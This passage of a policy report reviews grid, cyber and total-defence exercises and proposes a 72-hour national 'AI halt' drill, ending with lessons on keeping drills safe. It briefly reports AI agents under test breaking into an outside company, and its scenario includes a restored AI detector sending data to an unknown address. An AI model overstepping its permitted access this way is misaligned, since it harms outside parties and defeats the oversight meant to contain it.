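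The organisers send the players events one at a time from a prepared list. A message might tell a control room that a drone has hit a transformer. The operators work out which customers would lose power, call the neighbouring company and record what they would do, while the real transformer keeps running. Executives and senior officials from the United States and Canada then hold a one-day tabletop exercise. Manny Cancel, then head of the E-ISAC, told ASIS International (2024), an association of security professionals, that the aim is to start answering hard questions, including "What are the restoration priorities?"

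Cyber Storm covers many industries at once. CISA, the US cyber-security agency, runs it roughly every two years. The players, who include lawyers, press officers, IT managers and executives, also take part from their own organisations, by message. HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* notes that the exercise is where many of them first meet the people they would work with in a crisis.

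Locked Shields is the only one of the three with a live opponent. NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) has run it every year since 2010, mainly from Tallinn, Estonia. Teams defend simulated networks while a group of attackers tries to break in. They must also handle legal questions, public communication, computer forensics and national decision-making, according to CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). The organisers score and rank the teams.

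Scores influence what teams practise. If the organisers counted only blocked attacks, a team could do well by disconnecting everything, including the services it was meant to protect. In 2025 CCDCOE redesigned the Locked Shields scoring to reward collaboration and resilience, according to its *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025). An AI halt exercise needs a similar score, based on how long each essential service stays above its lowest acceptable output.

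### GridEx VIII, November 2025

More than 370 organisations took part in the latest GridEx on 18 and 19 November 2025, 48% more than in 2023, and the executive tabletop followed on 20 November (American Public Power Association, 2025). The scenario was a coordinated attack by a hostile state. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) says the scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats. In one part, several drones targeted a nuclear plant's switchyard and a transformer station.

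NERC published its report on 2 March 2026. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reproduces three of the recommendations:

- Military bases and power companies should develop a shared picture of how much electricity the bases' critical sites need and what could interrupt it.
- Reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across wide regions, should improve communication with the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, through which industry executives deal with the government in an emergency.
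- The US and Canadian governments should work with industry to identify technology that companies may legally use against drones, and explain what help the government can give.

The drone recommendation came from a gap in the companies' legal powers. Utility Dive reports that power companies can detect drones near their equipment but generally can't act until the drones are on the ground, because US law treats a drone like any other aircraft. Agencies had also given the companies differing guidance. Lawyers could have found this gap without an exercise, but GridEx showed many companies at once that it would matter in an attack. A law signed in December 2025 gave state and local police more power to act against drones, but GridEx probably had little to do with it, since the law came only a month after the exercise and before NERC's report.

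Neither these recommendations nor Utility Dive's account of the report mentions AI. The players faced a human enemy and kept whatever AI tools their companies normally used, so the exercise gave no evidence of how they would manage without those tools.

### Cyber Storm IX and the edition planned for 2026

The latest Cyber Storm with published results took place in April 2024, when over 2,200 participants responded to a simulated attack on cloud resources, the computing that companies rent from providers such as Amazon. In the scenario, an attacker broke into networks modelled on those of the food and agriculture industry, and the disruption spread through farms and factories to distributors and shops. Under the usual cloud contracts, the provider protects some parts of the system and the customer protects the rest. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* says participants looked for ways to become more resilient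 under this arrangement.

An AI halt would raise the same question about who is responsible for what. If the imaginary hospital's triage software stops, the hospital may expect the software company to supply a replacement, while the software company may consider the outage the AI provider's responsibility. Cyber Storm's food scenario also resembles the hospital's problem with its wholesaler, because a fault at one company can stop work at another. But the participants were responding to an attack on cloud services, and none of them had to keep working after losing AI.

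CISA planned the tenth edition for autumn 2026, with 2,000 owners and operators of critical infrastructure. No results were public by October.

It is hard to tell from Cyber Storm whether the country is getting better at handling attacks, because each edition tests something different. The 2016 edition brought in retailers and health care, and the 2018 edition focused on devices other than ordinary computers, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII*. In the August 2020 edition, more than 2,000 people from about 210 organisations dealt remotely with weaknesses in the internet's core infrastructure. Varying the scenario exposes more kinds of weakness, but a better result may only reflect an easier scenario. An AI halt exercise could include the same event in every edition, such as the loss of a main telephone link, and compare how long the players take to work around it.

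### Locked Shields 2026

More than 4,000 people from 41 countries took part in Locked Shields 2026, which ended on 24 April, according to SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). Four countries took part in the first edition. Sixteen multinational teams defended simulated power grids, 5G networks, air defences, military command systems and an election system, which the organisers added in 2026. A joint team from Latvia and Singapore won. Seven of its defenders worked for LMT, a Latvian telecommunications company, according to LMT's *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO’s Locked Shields 2026* (2026).

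AI played a larger part in Locked Shields than in the other two exercises. The 2025 edition included "AI-driven narratives". *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that, after the 2026 edition, a representative of the centre connected its most novel cyber lesson with AI. Participants writing on the forum of Dynatrace, a software company, said that AI was becoming more useful for live defence, but only when it fitted the defenders' work. They also said that blocking attackers' addresses one by one, a traditional defence, often works less well than it used to because many attacks now come from scattered sources.

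These comments suggest that some defenders already want AI help during an attack. Dynatrace sells software, so its forum is weak evidence of how much the tools improved the defence. The public accounts of the exercise name the best teams but don't compare teams that used AI with teams that didn't.

### Has the advice on communications been followed?

Three consecutive GridEx reports have made recommendations about emergency communications. Participants in GridEx VI, held in November 2021, found that a combined cyber and physical attack "severely strained" communications and could "essentially halt the grid restoration process", according to HSToday's *GridExVI Finds Communications Challenges That Could Cripple Response to Attacks*. NERC had designed that edition with telephone companies in mind. At a briefing on the report, Brandon Wales of CISA said grid operators had backups but needed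 to understand the minimum communications each location required to restore power, Utility Dive reports.

After GridEx VII, in November 2023, NERC recommended better transmission of critical data between control centres and options for maintaining voice calls. Its proposals included a hotline for reliability coordinators and a directory of satellite telephone numbers. According to Daily Energy Insider, Cancel said the lessons would be useless unless people acted on them. He added that several companies had already started work on some of the recommendations and that the E-ISAC was drawing up a plan for the others. In GridEx VIII, two years later, NERC again asked for better communication, this time between the coordinators and the executives' council.

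Communications may still have improved between the exercises. The first two reports were largely about equipment and the third was about procedures, so the companies may have fixed some of the telephone links and then discovered that people did not know how to use them together. The organisers also choose how severe the scenario is, and a severe enough attack will overload any communications system. But the problem is an old one, and NERC's 1999 drill and the 2025 Iberian blackout also exposed weak communications. The public reports do not show whether the hotline and the directory would work today.

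NERC did carry out another recommendation. Earlier reports had called for more small utilities and Canadian organisations to take part, and more of both did in 2025. Participation by small and medium-sized utilities rose by 70%, according to *GridEx VIII* (Graham, 2025). The E-ISAC also introduced "GridEx-in-a-Box", a kit with two short scenarios and a list of ready-made events from which a small company can choose.

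The E-ISAC could make these changes itself, but better emergency communications need money and agreement from many companies, telephone operators and government agencies. An AI halt exercise would probably have the same problem, so its organisers should give each recommendation to one body that can carry it out, with a result that somebody can check. For example, "Improve communication with AI providers" is too vague, but a caller can test "By 1 June, the ministry reaches the night engineer at each of the ten largest providers within 15 minutes."

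### What an AI halt exercise can borrow

Players in these exercises practise finding and calling the right people. An AI halt needs a different contact list, since a ministry that knows every power company may not know who answers at night for an AI provider, a cloud company or a reseller. The list should include the companies that supply software for hospital records and payments, because they would know which of their products had stopped. Organisers can check much of the list by calling every number before the exercise, so that players spend their time on harder problems.

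They also have to decide who speaks to the public. In June 2026, officials and Anthropic gave the press different accounts of the same afternoon, when only two models were involved. In an AI halt, people would want to know whether their bank and hospital still worked. If the health ministry told patients to keep their appointments while hospitals were cancelling them, many would travel for nothing. Press officers from the ministry and hospitals could practise agreeing on one statement under time pressure, as Locked Shields teams practise public communication alongside the technical work.

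Competing AI companies would need to share information quickly, as rival power companies already do by reporting threats through the E-ISAC. Suppose one AI provider discovers that a reseller has kept the provider's models running after the stop order. Other providers that sell through the same reseller need that warning within minutes, but the first provider may hesitate to reveal a fault that customers could sue over. A government could check during an exercise whether AI providers would need legal protection like that in the year-2000 disclosure law.

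An AI halt wouldn't cut telephone lines by itself, but it could make some companies harder to reach. Those that answer their phones with AI, as the hospital's wholesaler does, would leave their remaining staff with far more calls. Wales's point about minimum communications applies here. The hospital might decide that it can't operate safely without direct lines to ambulance control, the wholesaler, the blood bank and two neighbouring hospitals. It could then arrange a backup for those five links first.

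GridEx VIII also suggests that organisers should look for actions that players want to take but have no legal power to. In an AI halt, a cloud company might see an agent still running on a customer's rented computers and be unsure whether it is allowed to switch them off. Evaluators can record each time a player says "we would do this if we were allowed to" and send the list to lawyers afterwards.

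### Where these exercises are a poor guide

Most participants volunteer, and they are probably better prepared than organisations that stay away. Even after growing in 2025, GridEx had just over 370 participating organisations, while NERC's 1999 list had more than 3,000 electricity providers. The two numbers count slightly different things, but most providers clearly did not take part. Requiring companies to test their plans can help. American grid rules require some companies to test their plans for cyber incidents at least every 15 months and others at least every 36 months, and Graham says that GridEx can help meet these requirements. GridEx takes place only every 24 months, so a company with the 15-month deadline needs another test in between, which it can run using the E-ISAC's kits.

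Outsiders also learn little about individual results. NERC's public report combines observations from hundreds of organisations, so the hospital can't use it to find out whether its own power company did well. The US government doesn't release any results from the national-level exercises that Congress requires, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report. Legis1 adds that auditors found in 2020 that FEMA had no formal way to track whether agencies acted on the lessons. The Department of Homeland Security has since introduced a tracking system, and the researchers suggested that Congress check how well it works.

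To avoid helping attackers, the organisers could publish only the number of services that met their minimum and give each service its own results in private.

None of these exercises interrupts a real public service, such as medical treatment or electricity supply. Locked Shields comes closest to real work, because the defenders use real tools and can lose control of their simulated systems.

They also train people to restore systems as soon as possible, whereas in an AI halt players would have to leave working software switched off despite growing pressure to restore it. CISA is preparing exercises that more closely resemble an AI halt. In October 2026 its acting director, Nick Andersen, announced a tabletop programme for infrastructure operators as part of an initiative named CI Fortify. MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises* reports that the programme will help operators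 assess whether they can isolate compromised systems and restore critical work, and that Andersen urged them to determine the minimum level of operations they must maintain. The programme is about cyberattacks, but operators could use the same minimum to plan for an AI halt.

Defenders who can use AI during an exercise may perform much better than they would in a halt. Locked Shields organisers could measure the difference by removing AI tools from eight of the 16 teams, chosen by lot, and comparing how long each group kept its simulated services running. With only 16 teams, they would have to repeat the comparison over several years. The results would help officials decide whether to exempt defensive AI tools from a halt, a question that RAND's games left open.

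### A 72-hour AI halt exercise

The following exercise uses GridEx's distributed play and runs for three days and nights without a break. The participants are the ministry that issues the stop order, ten AI providers, two cloud companies, a power company, a telephone company, two banks, the ambulance service, the imaginary hospital and its wholesaler. Real services keep their AI and their normal staff. Additional staff play the exercise without AI, and an evaluator at each site enforces this. The organisers send the same five events to everyone who would notice them in a real halt.

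| Time | Event | Who has to act | What evaluators record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 (Tuesday, 2 a.m.) | The ministry orders all ten providers to stop. The hospital learns of it only when its triage rankings disappear | Providers, night staff at every service | Minutes until each service knows that this is a national halt and not a local fault |
| Hour 7 | The wholesaler's AI telephone line is dead, and calls to its staff get a busy signal | Hospital, wholesaler, telephone company | Minutes until the hospital places an urgent drug order by another route |
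| Hour 20 | Rumours spread that bank accounts are frozen, and two ministries draft conflicting statements | Ministries, banks | Minutes until all of them issue the same statement, and whether it is correct |
| Hour 38 | One provider finds that a reseller is still running its models. Four other providers use the same reseller | Providers, cloud companies, ministry | Minutes until all four have the warning, and who blocked or delayed it |
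| Hour 60 | The power company asks for its AI attack detector back, and the hospital asks for its triage model | Ministry | Who decides, on what evidence, and whether other services get the same answer |

The first event comes at night because a provider's day staff would probably respond faster. At hour 7 the morning shift arrives at the hospital, so the outgoing night staff have to brief colleagues who have just learned of the problem. By hour 60 some players will be on their third shift, and the exercise measures fatigue among other things.

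The ministry may refuse both requests at hour 60 or grant one of them. If it restores the attack detector, the organisers tell the players two hours later that the detector has begun sending data to an unknown address. The ministry then has to switch it off again and explain why it made an exception. If the ministry refuses both requests, the organisers announce a cyberattack that the detector would probably have caught. Because each choice causes a problem, the officials can't pass the exercise by guessing which answer the organisers prefer.

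A three-day exercise also reveals staff shortages that a single shift would not. In the AI-free shift, the hospital's wards together needed 30 hours of coordinators' time every 12 hours. If nights are as busy as days, they would need 180 hours over three days. A coordinator working 12 hours a day can supply 36 of those hours, so the hospital needs five coordinators and has two. Training a third after the ward tests would still leave it two short.

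The organisers stop the exercise at hour 72, but the halt in the scenario continues. Before leaving, each organisation has to hand in a staffing plan for the next seven days and a list of the work it would stop. An evaluator then phones a sample of the people named in the plan and asks whether they could come in.

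## Rehearse with the whole population: Nordic and Swiss total-defence exercises

The 72-hour exercise involves ministries, companies and hospitals, but nobody in it plays the patients and shoppers who would live through an AI halt. If people who could have waited until morning fill the imaginary hospital's emergency department, triage may break down even though every nurse knows the printed scale. Sweden, Finland and Norway have a system called total defence, in which residents have duties in a crisis or war alongside the armed forces, authorities and companies. Switzerland used the same term during the Cold War and now has a looser arrangement, the Swiss Security Network, which links the federal government, the 26 cantons and outside partners.

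### Who has which duties

According to *Tillsammans försvarar vi Sverige och varandra*, a leaflet from the Swedish air force volunteers (Flygvapenfrivilliga), authorities, regions, municipalities, companies and organisations are responsible for keeping society working, while everyone living in Sweden shares responsibility for its security. Regions run the hospitals, for example, and municipalities provide water and elderly care. Residents look after themselves and their neighbours as far as they can, so that help can go first to people who can't manage on their own.

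An AI halt plan could divide the work similarly. Providers would switch off their models, hospitals and shops would use their fallbacks, and residents would put off whatever can wait. The plan has to assign these duties beforehand, because a household can't stock up on medicine after the pharmacy's ordering system has stopped.

### Sweden's exercise of 2020

In November 2019 Sweden began its first national total-defence exercise in more than 30 years. The armed forces (Försvarsmakten) and the civil contingencies agency (MSB) led it together. Their fact sheet, *Totalförsvarsövning 2020*, gives a total of just over 400 participants, including agencies, municipalities, companies and voluntary groups. The armed forces put the number of government agencies and other key bodies at more than 60. In the scenario, the government had mobilised the country, and participants had to protect essential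 services and civilians and defend Sweden against an armed attack.

The organisers postponed the large exercise planned for spring 2020 when Covid-19 arrived. By then, according to MSB, nearly 5,000 key people in the counties, 98% of municipalities and all the regions had taken part in some activity. MSB later reported that some parts of the exercise had moved to 2021 and others would not take place.

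The 98% figure overstates how much of Sweden rehearsed, because a municipality counts as a participant even if only its crisis staff takes part. The 5,000 participants were officials and managers, about one in 2,000 of Sweden's just over ten million residents.

It is hard to say how much the exercise achieved. Agencies in charge of the preparedness projects that MSB funded, including work on the exercise, told MSB that about 70% of the completed projects had strengthened civil defence, down from 80% a year earlier. They were judging their own work, and the figure covers many projects besides the exercise. RUSI's *Northern Composure*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, suggests that other democracies should follow Sweden's example, but it rests on initial findings from an exercise that the pandemic had interrupted.

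For Swedish Defence University's *Structured exercises strengthen civil-military cooperation in total defence* (2025), researchers observed a Swedish civil-military exercise in June 2024. They found that it could improve cooperation if it had a clear teaching structure and the right mix of participants. The university's *Leadership and trust crucial for successful crisis exercises* (2025) describes obstacles to success: weak leadership, too few chances to share knowledge, and groups in which people don't feel safe speaking up. The first study is qualitative and covers one exercise, so it can't show how much better the participants would do in a real crisis.

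The pandemic also showed that a real emergency can cancel a rehearsal at any time, so planners of an AI halt exercise should build it from parts that are useful on their own. If the hospital and its wholesaler have already finished their joint test, they keep what they learned even if a flood cancels the regional exercise.

### Card payments without a connection

Sweden's most concrete preparation for digital disruption concerns shopping. Few Swedes pay with cash, and a card terminal normally contacts the customer's bank before it accepts a payment. In autumn 2024 the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, began work on a way for people to buy essential goods by card during disruptions of up to seven days. Banks, card networks and shops agreed on the plan in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. Riksbank's *Offline payments* explains the steps:

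1. The customer inserts a physical card and enters the PIN.
2. The chip on the card approves the purchase itself, up to a certain amount.
3. The terminal stores the transaction.
4. When the connection returns, the terminal sends the transaction on, the shop gets its money and the bank charges the customer.

The amount has to be limited because the chip can't check the account balance. The agreement covers food, medicine and fuel at staffed petrol stations, and applies to most Visa and Mastercard cards that seven issuers have given to adults. Phones and contactless payments don't work offline. According to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026), the bank is now investigating an offline version of Swish, the Swedish mobile payment service.

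Before the launch, Riksbank governor Erik Thedéen urged residents to have both cards and cash and to use them regularly, Finextra reports. Regular use matters because someone who pays by phone for two years may forget their PIN. In March 2026 the bank advised households to hold several means of payment, including cards from different networks, according to Payment Expert (2026). It had earlier supported proposals to require supermarkets, health care and other essential services to accept cash.

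Offline cards might help less in an AI halt than in an internet failure. Suppose a bank uses AI to detect fraud and blocks doubtful payments when that check is unavailable. The shop's terminal would still be connected, so it might pass on the bank's refusal and never switch to offline mode. Planners should ask banks what their systems would do, and whether shops could switch their terminals to offline mode by hand. If they could not, residents would need cash.

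A town could test the offline system by having one checkout in each supermarket accept only chip and PIN for a morning, with another checkout working normally beside it. Staff would invite customers to try the chip-and-PIN checkout and count how many could pay. If 200 customers agree, 150 have a physical card with them and 120 of those remember the PIN, 60% could have bought food. Customers who refuse are probably less likely to have a card and PIN ready, so the true share would be lower.

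### Three Swiss exercises

Switzerland gave up regular national exercises after the Cold War. The federal government and the cantons went 22 years without a joint exercise, according to the defence ministry's full evaluation of the 2019 exercise, *Sicherheitsverbundsübung 2019 Schlussbericht* (VBS, 2020). They have held three large ones since.

| Year | Scenario | Participants | Method | Weakness |
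|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Months of power shortage after a cyberattack, a 48-hour blackout and a flu pandemic | All cantons, the seven federal ministries and infrastructure companies | Mostly discussions lasting one or two days | No canton named a specific plan for a long power shortage |
| 2019 | Prolonged terrorist threat | All cantons, federal bodies and Liechtenstein | Four situation reports over 18 months, then 52 hours of staff work | The public heard many voices, and the top federal politicians were largely absent |
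| 2025 | Hybrid attack, which combines methods such as sabotage and cyberattacks | Federal government and cantons | Simulated crisis | The shared information system failed several times |

The 2014 scenario comes closest to an AI halt because most of the damage came from a long, partial loss. Projektorganisation SVU 14's *Schlussbericht SVU 14* (2015), the organisers' evaluation, describes a Switzerland with only 70% of its normal electricity from September, at first with unpredictable cuts and later with rationing. The grid then failed completely for two days. The scenario also included a flu pandemic that infected a quarter of the population and killed 8,000 people. The organisers concluded that the shortage did far more harm than the blackout or the pandemic, and that even a shortage of several days would cause an emergency. An AI halt exercise should therefore also test a slow, uneven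 loss, in which some services get their AI back weeks before others.

To save resources, the organisers had participants compare their plans with the scenario, without switching off any electricity, and let them decide how much work to put in. Nearly all cantons had a plan for informing the public, but these plans depended on electricity. All but one canton said they could replace their electronic tools with paper and maps, yet two kept important documents only on computers. The evaluators inferred that the command staffs would lose much of their ability to work after a few hours without power.

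None of the participants dealt with the return to normal, and no canton described how it would check whether its measures were working. Cantons that had been through a real disaster, such as the 2005 floods, were more serious than the others about keeping staff going for weeks.

Cantons also pointed out that nobody had defined the lowest acceptable level of services such as health care, and they expected the federal government to do it. Each hospital can set its own minimum, but if those minimums differ, residents of one town might get treatment that a hospital in the next town has cancelled.

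The 2019 exercise was longer and harder. save.ch's *Switzerland is prepared for a terror threat* reports that about 2,000 senior staff from 70 federal and cantonal teams took part. Organisers spread the early part over 18 months so that the police, the army and civil protection could adjust their plans as a fictional terrorist group became more dangerous. A 52-hour exercise followed from 11 to 13 November and included a simulated attack on Zurich's main station with 47 deaths. To imitate public pressure, a media team published about 450 articles, 150 radio bulletins and nearly 1,000 social media posts.

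VBS's *Sicherheitsverbundsübung 2019 Schlussbericht Kurzversion* (2020), the short version of the evaluation, reports that the police did well. One canton said its civil protection staff had been busy but not really challenged, partly because the script gave them too few concrete events. The organisers noted that a script has to name the blocked road, not just announce heavy traffic across the country. The script for an AI halt exercise should likewise name specific events, such as a particular pharmacy running out of insulin.

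Communication with residents was weaker. In a storyline about poisoned food, cantons issued their own statements, and no single national figure spoke for everyone. Some authorities labelled scripted events "fake news" without dealing with them. In an AI halt, many people would suspect that the announcement was fake, so the government would need a spokesperson residents already know and a second channel for checking the message.

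Covid-19 reached Switzerland about three months later. The organisers say working relationships formed in the exercise helped, and that the army's planning for a partial mobilisation was useful when it had to call up soldiers. This is plausible, but they were assessing their own exercise, and nobody can know how the country would have done without it.

Ziegler (2025), in *IT breakdown paralyzes major federal crisis exercise*, reports that the system meant to give everyone the same picture of events had several unplanned breakdowns during the 2025 exercise. The civil protection office confirmed that access was slow or impossible on the morning of 6 November. For a time, cantonal staffs couldn't tell which messages were current. Other parts of the exercise may have gone well. BACS, the federal cyber-security office, says it tested and developed the country's procedures for cyber crises.

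### Gaps that keep coming back

Evaluators had already noted the need for a better shared picture in 2014. They also recommended a secure data network, and found that their conclusions largely matched those of a federal exercise in 2009. The responsible offices then had to report on their progress each year. By 2019 they had carried out half of the 16 recommendations, and many others had become part of their routine work. Two, the shared picture and the secure network, went forward to the next round.

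The 2019 exercise tested a new version of the information system, which the organisers thought was an improvement. Yet similar faults appeared in 2024 and 2025. Some of the delay is understandable, since a national network costs more and takes longer to set up than a new contact list. But the pattern resembles the repeated advice on communications after GridEx, and it gives reason to doubt that exercises alone get expensive problems fixed.

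The faults can also affect people who are easy to overlook. In 2024 the authorities rehearsed a serious accident at the Gösgen nuclear plant. NZZ am Sonntag obtained the evaluation under freedom-of-information law, and its article *Das Katastrophenamt* (2025) reports that children and pregnant women had been forgotten. Ziegler adds that the federal alarm centre sent out contradictory information. In an AI halt, people who use AI to translate letters or describe what a camera sees could suddenly lose part of their independence. The authorities need a list of organisations that can reach these people, and some of them should take part in the exercise.

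### Reading the brochure and having the supplies

Most participants in these exercises were staff at their desks, so the results are weak evidence about households. In 2014 canton representatives thought that most of the population was insufficiently prepared, both mentally and materially, though they did not base this on a count.

A municipality can count prepared households, but the result depends on the question. Someone can read a brochure on emergency supplies and buy nothing, and someone else may have bought supplies years ago and since used them up. Suppose, as an invented example, that a municipality draws 400 households at random. Of these, 300 remember the brochure, 180 say they have a week's supply of their regular medicines, and 120 can show it to a visiting nurse. The municipality could report readiness of 75%, 45% or 30%, but the hospital can use only the lowest figure to estimate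 how many households could manage if deliveries stopped. The municipality should report households that refuse the visit separately, because they may be worse prepared than the rest.

Even supplies are no guarantee that people can use them. For each item, the check should come as close as possible to what a resident would have to do:

| What residents need | Weak question | Better check |
|---|---|---|
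| A way to pay | Do you own a bank card? | Pay at a test checkout with chip and PIN, or in cash |
| Regular medicines | Do you have enough at home? | Count the days left of each medicine |
| Reliable information | Did you get the leaflet? | Name the official radio station or website without looking it up |
| Patience | Would you accept a longer wait? | Compare the number of non-urgent visits before and during an AI-free shift |

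### Would it work in other countries?

Sweden, with about ten million people, and Switzerland, with about nine million, are small, rich countries that have conscription. In the 2019 exercise, the Swiss army planned to have up to 8,500 soldiers ready at short notice and another 2,100 in reserve. Soldiers could deliver medicines or carry messages between hospitals, though they can't replace triage nurses. A country without conscripts would have to find people for this work elsewhere.

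Residents of both countries also tend to trust their authorities, and Sweden faces a visible military threat. Thedéen cited the worsening security situation in the region to justify the payments work. The danger behind an AI halt would be much harder to see. On the first morning, many people would notice only that a useful service had gone, and some would think the government had overreacted.

This is the best reason to doubt that the Nordic model would transfer, but it has a partial answer. A week's medicine, some cash and a battery radio are also useful in a power cut, a cyberattack or a flood, so a government can ask people to keep them without first persuading everyone that AI is dangerous. It should also prefer measures that need little effort from households. The Riksbank's agreement, for example, depended mainly on seven card issuers, two card networks and some large retailers. A country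 with less trust in its government might find that kind of agreement easier to copy than household stockpiling.

### A proposal for the United States

*The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), a Small Wars Journal essay by retired US Army officer George Franco, proposes adapting American civil defence to cyberattacks carried out with AI, using Sweden and Taiwan as models. Franco's central argument is that each community has to be able to help itself, because unaffected states send help after a hurricane but an AI-driven attack could hit many regions at once. He recommends training volunteers, stocking food, fuel and medicine locally, preparing hospitals to work with damaged computer systems, and encouraging households to keep cash and backup power. He also wants critical industries to adopt the US military's rule of having three backups for every essential system, some of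 which shouldn't depend on the internet.

The essay is one person's opinion and contains no cost estimates or tests. Franco also considers a different emergency, in which attackers use AI and defenders still have theirs. His point about geography applies even more strongly to an AI halt, because every region would lose AI by design. Some of his advice matters less in a halt, which shouldn't cut off electricity unless the power company depends on AI. A household would therefore get more use from cash and medicine than from a generator.

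### What to ask of residents in an AI halt

Residents would need a way to pay, enough regular medicine and a source of information that doesn't use AI. Many people now get information by asking a chatbot, which they couldn't do in a halt. In 2014 Swiss cantons suggested broadcasting official information at fixed times, which would suit an AI halt well. If people know that the next announcement comes at 6 p.m., fewer will ring the hospital at noon to ask whether it is open.

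The government might also have to ask people to switch off AI models on their own computers. It couldn't check most homes, so it would depend on their cooperation. In a rehearsal, officials could at least test whether the instructions are clear by asking 50 volunteers with different levels of skill to find and stop a harmless program that behaves like a model running in the background.

Waiting is harder to practise, but it may make the largest difference to the hospital. In the simulated night shift, nurses left two patients an hour unranked. They would keep up if two people an hour with minor complaints waited at home until morning. But someone with chest pain who has heard an appeal to spare the hospital might also wait, until it is too late. The appeal therefore has to list the symptoms that always justify an ambulance, and doctors should test it by reading it to ordinary residents and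 asking what they would do in ten invented cases.

The hospital could then try the message during an AI-free shift. A week earlier, it would send a leaflet explaining which complaints can wait to a randomly chosen half of the region's postal districts. It would clearly mark the leaflet as an exercise to avoid a false alarm. Afterwards, the hospital would compare the two halves, counting non-urgent visits and patients who came in later than they should have. If visits fell by a fifth but the leaflet led even one patient to delay treatment for a heart attack, doctors would have to rewrite the message before anyone used it again.

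## Keep the drill from causing an accident or a false alarm

If someone having a heart attack stayed home because of the hospital's leaflet, the rehearsal would have hurt a patient even though nobody had switched anything off. Live tests can do much more damage. Tests in other fields have destroyed a reactor, stopped a bank's payments, killed seafarers and put American nuclear forces on alert. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into an outside company. Organisers of an AI-free day can take most of their safety rules from these cases.

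### Chernobyl: carrying on after the plan had failed

A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, and the emergency generators take time to start. According to Hong Kong Observatory's *The Chernobyl accident*, the staff at unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear plant ran a test in April 1986 to find out whether a turbine that was slowing down could supply enough electricity until the generators started.

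They planned to begin with the reactor producing 700 megawatts of heat. Shortly after midnight on 26 April the power fell to 30 megawatts, and they could not bring it back to the planned level. They changed the procedure on the spot and started the test at 200 megawatts. By then they had withdrawn almost all the control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction, and the reactor had become highly unstable. Extra steam in the core raised the power, which produced more steam.

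*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, concluded that the emergency shutdown probably made the accident worse. Graphite sections on the control rods briefly raised the power in the lower part of the core as the rods went in. Engineers at another plant had discovered this fault in 1983, but nobody corrected it. The advisers said that nobody knows for certain what started the final power surge.

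The staff had also switched off the emergency cooling system the previous afternoon. The chief engineer had authorised this as a step in the test, and the advisers believe it did not affect the accident. They still criticised the staff for running the reactor without the system for about 11 hours, far longer than the test required.

Soviet experts at first blamed the operators almost entirely. The 1992 inquiry shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design but still condemned the unapproved changes to the test. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, defends the preparations, saying that the safety section of the test plan looked blank but that staff had taken all the necessary precautions. Even if that is right, precautions for a reactor at 700 megawatts may not protect one at 200 megawatts.

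The advisers' rule is that a test should stop when its plan doesn't work, and that any change should go through a review agreed beforehand. Managers at the imaginary hospital will face the same temptation to carry on. Suppose the plan for an AI-free shift requires three triage nurses and one calls in sick. The managers will want to go ahead with two because the wholesaler and the neighbouring hospitals are ready, but they should postpone the test.

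### ING: a test that damaged the equipment

On Saturday 10 September 2016, ING Bank tested the fire-suppression system at its main data centre in Bucharest. The system floods a room with an inert gas, and the noise of the escaping gas damaged dozens of hard drives. Customers could not use debit cards or online banking from 1 p.m. to 11 p.m. DCD's *Noise from fire drill breaks ING Bank data center* cites a Romanian news site's figure of more than one million people affected. "The drill went as designed, but we had collateral damage," the bank's spokeswoman said, according to OODA Loop's *A Loud Sound Just Shut Down a Bank's Data Center for 10 Hours* (2016).

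The bank could have known about the danger. Tsakiris, Bigan and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling of noise reduction for Datacentre buildings fire protection*, found reports of similar damage in every year since 2008. ING had a backup data centre a couple of miles away. If it had moved its customers there before the test, as Facebook did before isolating a data centre, the noise would still have ruined the drives but probably interrupted far fewer payments.

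The hospital should therefore ask what else shutting down the triage model could break. For example, blocking the model's network connection might also cut off laboratory results that use the same connection. Testing the shutdown on a spare copy of the system would reveal this before it affected any patient.

### Lifeboats: people hurt in practice

For its *Review of Lifeboat and Launching Systems' Accidents* (2001), Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) searched ten years of its records. It found that lifeboat accidents had killed 12 seafarers and injured 87, all during training or testing, with experienced people doing or supervising the work. MAIB puts these deaths at 16% of all deaths on merchant ships, but it counted 73 other deaths, so the share is 14% (12 of 85).

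In the same ten years MAIB received no report of a ship using its lifeboats to escape. It knew of evacuations under other countries' flags, including one in 1999 in which everyone aboard a cruise ship got away safely, so lifeboats still had a use. MAIB also did not count the drills that went well, and without that number nobody can work out the risk of a single drill.

Seven of the 12 deaths involved the hooks that hold the boat. International rules required newer ships to have hooks that could open while still carrying the boat's weight, and a hook that opened too early dropped the boat. The crew had often not reset the hook properly after the previous launch, so a mistake at the end of one drill caused an accident in the next. The closed valves at Three Mile Island may also have been left that way after a pump test two days before.

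Crews have also bypassed safeguards to finish a drill. *Container vessel "Nicolai Maersk", fatality during lifeboat drill, Auckland, 13 February 2001*, a report by New Zealand's accident investigators (TAIC), describes a winch motor that kept cutting out while the crew hoisted a lifeboat. The crew worked an electrical switch by hand, which bypassed the devices meant to stop the winch at its limit, and someone died.

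Ships once had to launch each lifeboat every three months with its crew aboard. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, later changed the rules. Since July 2006, the crew has had to manoeuvre the boat in the water but has not had to be aboard while it is lowered. IMO's *Measures to Prevent Accidents with Lifeboats* (2009), a paper from several governments, shipping groups and a transport union, reported that some port authorities still demanded a crew aboard during lowering. IMO confirmed later that year that the rule did not require this.

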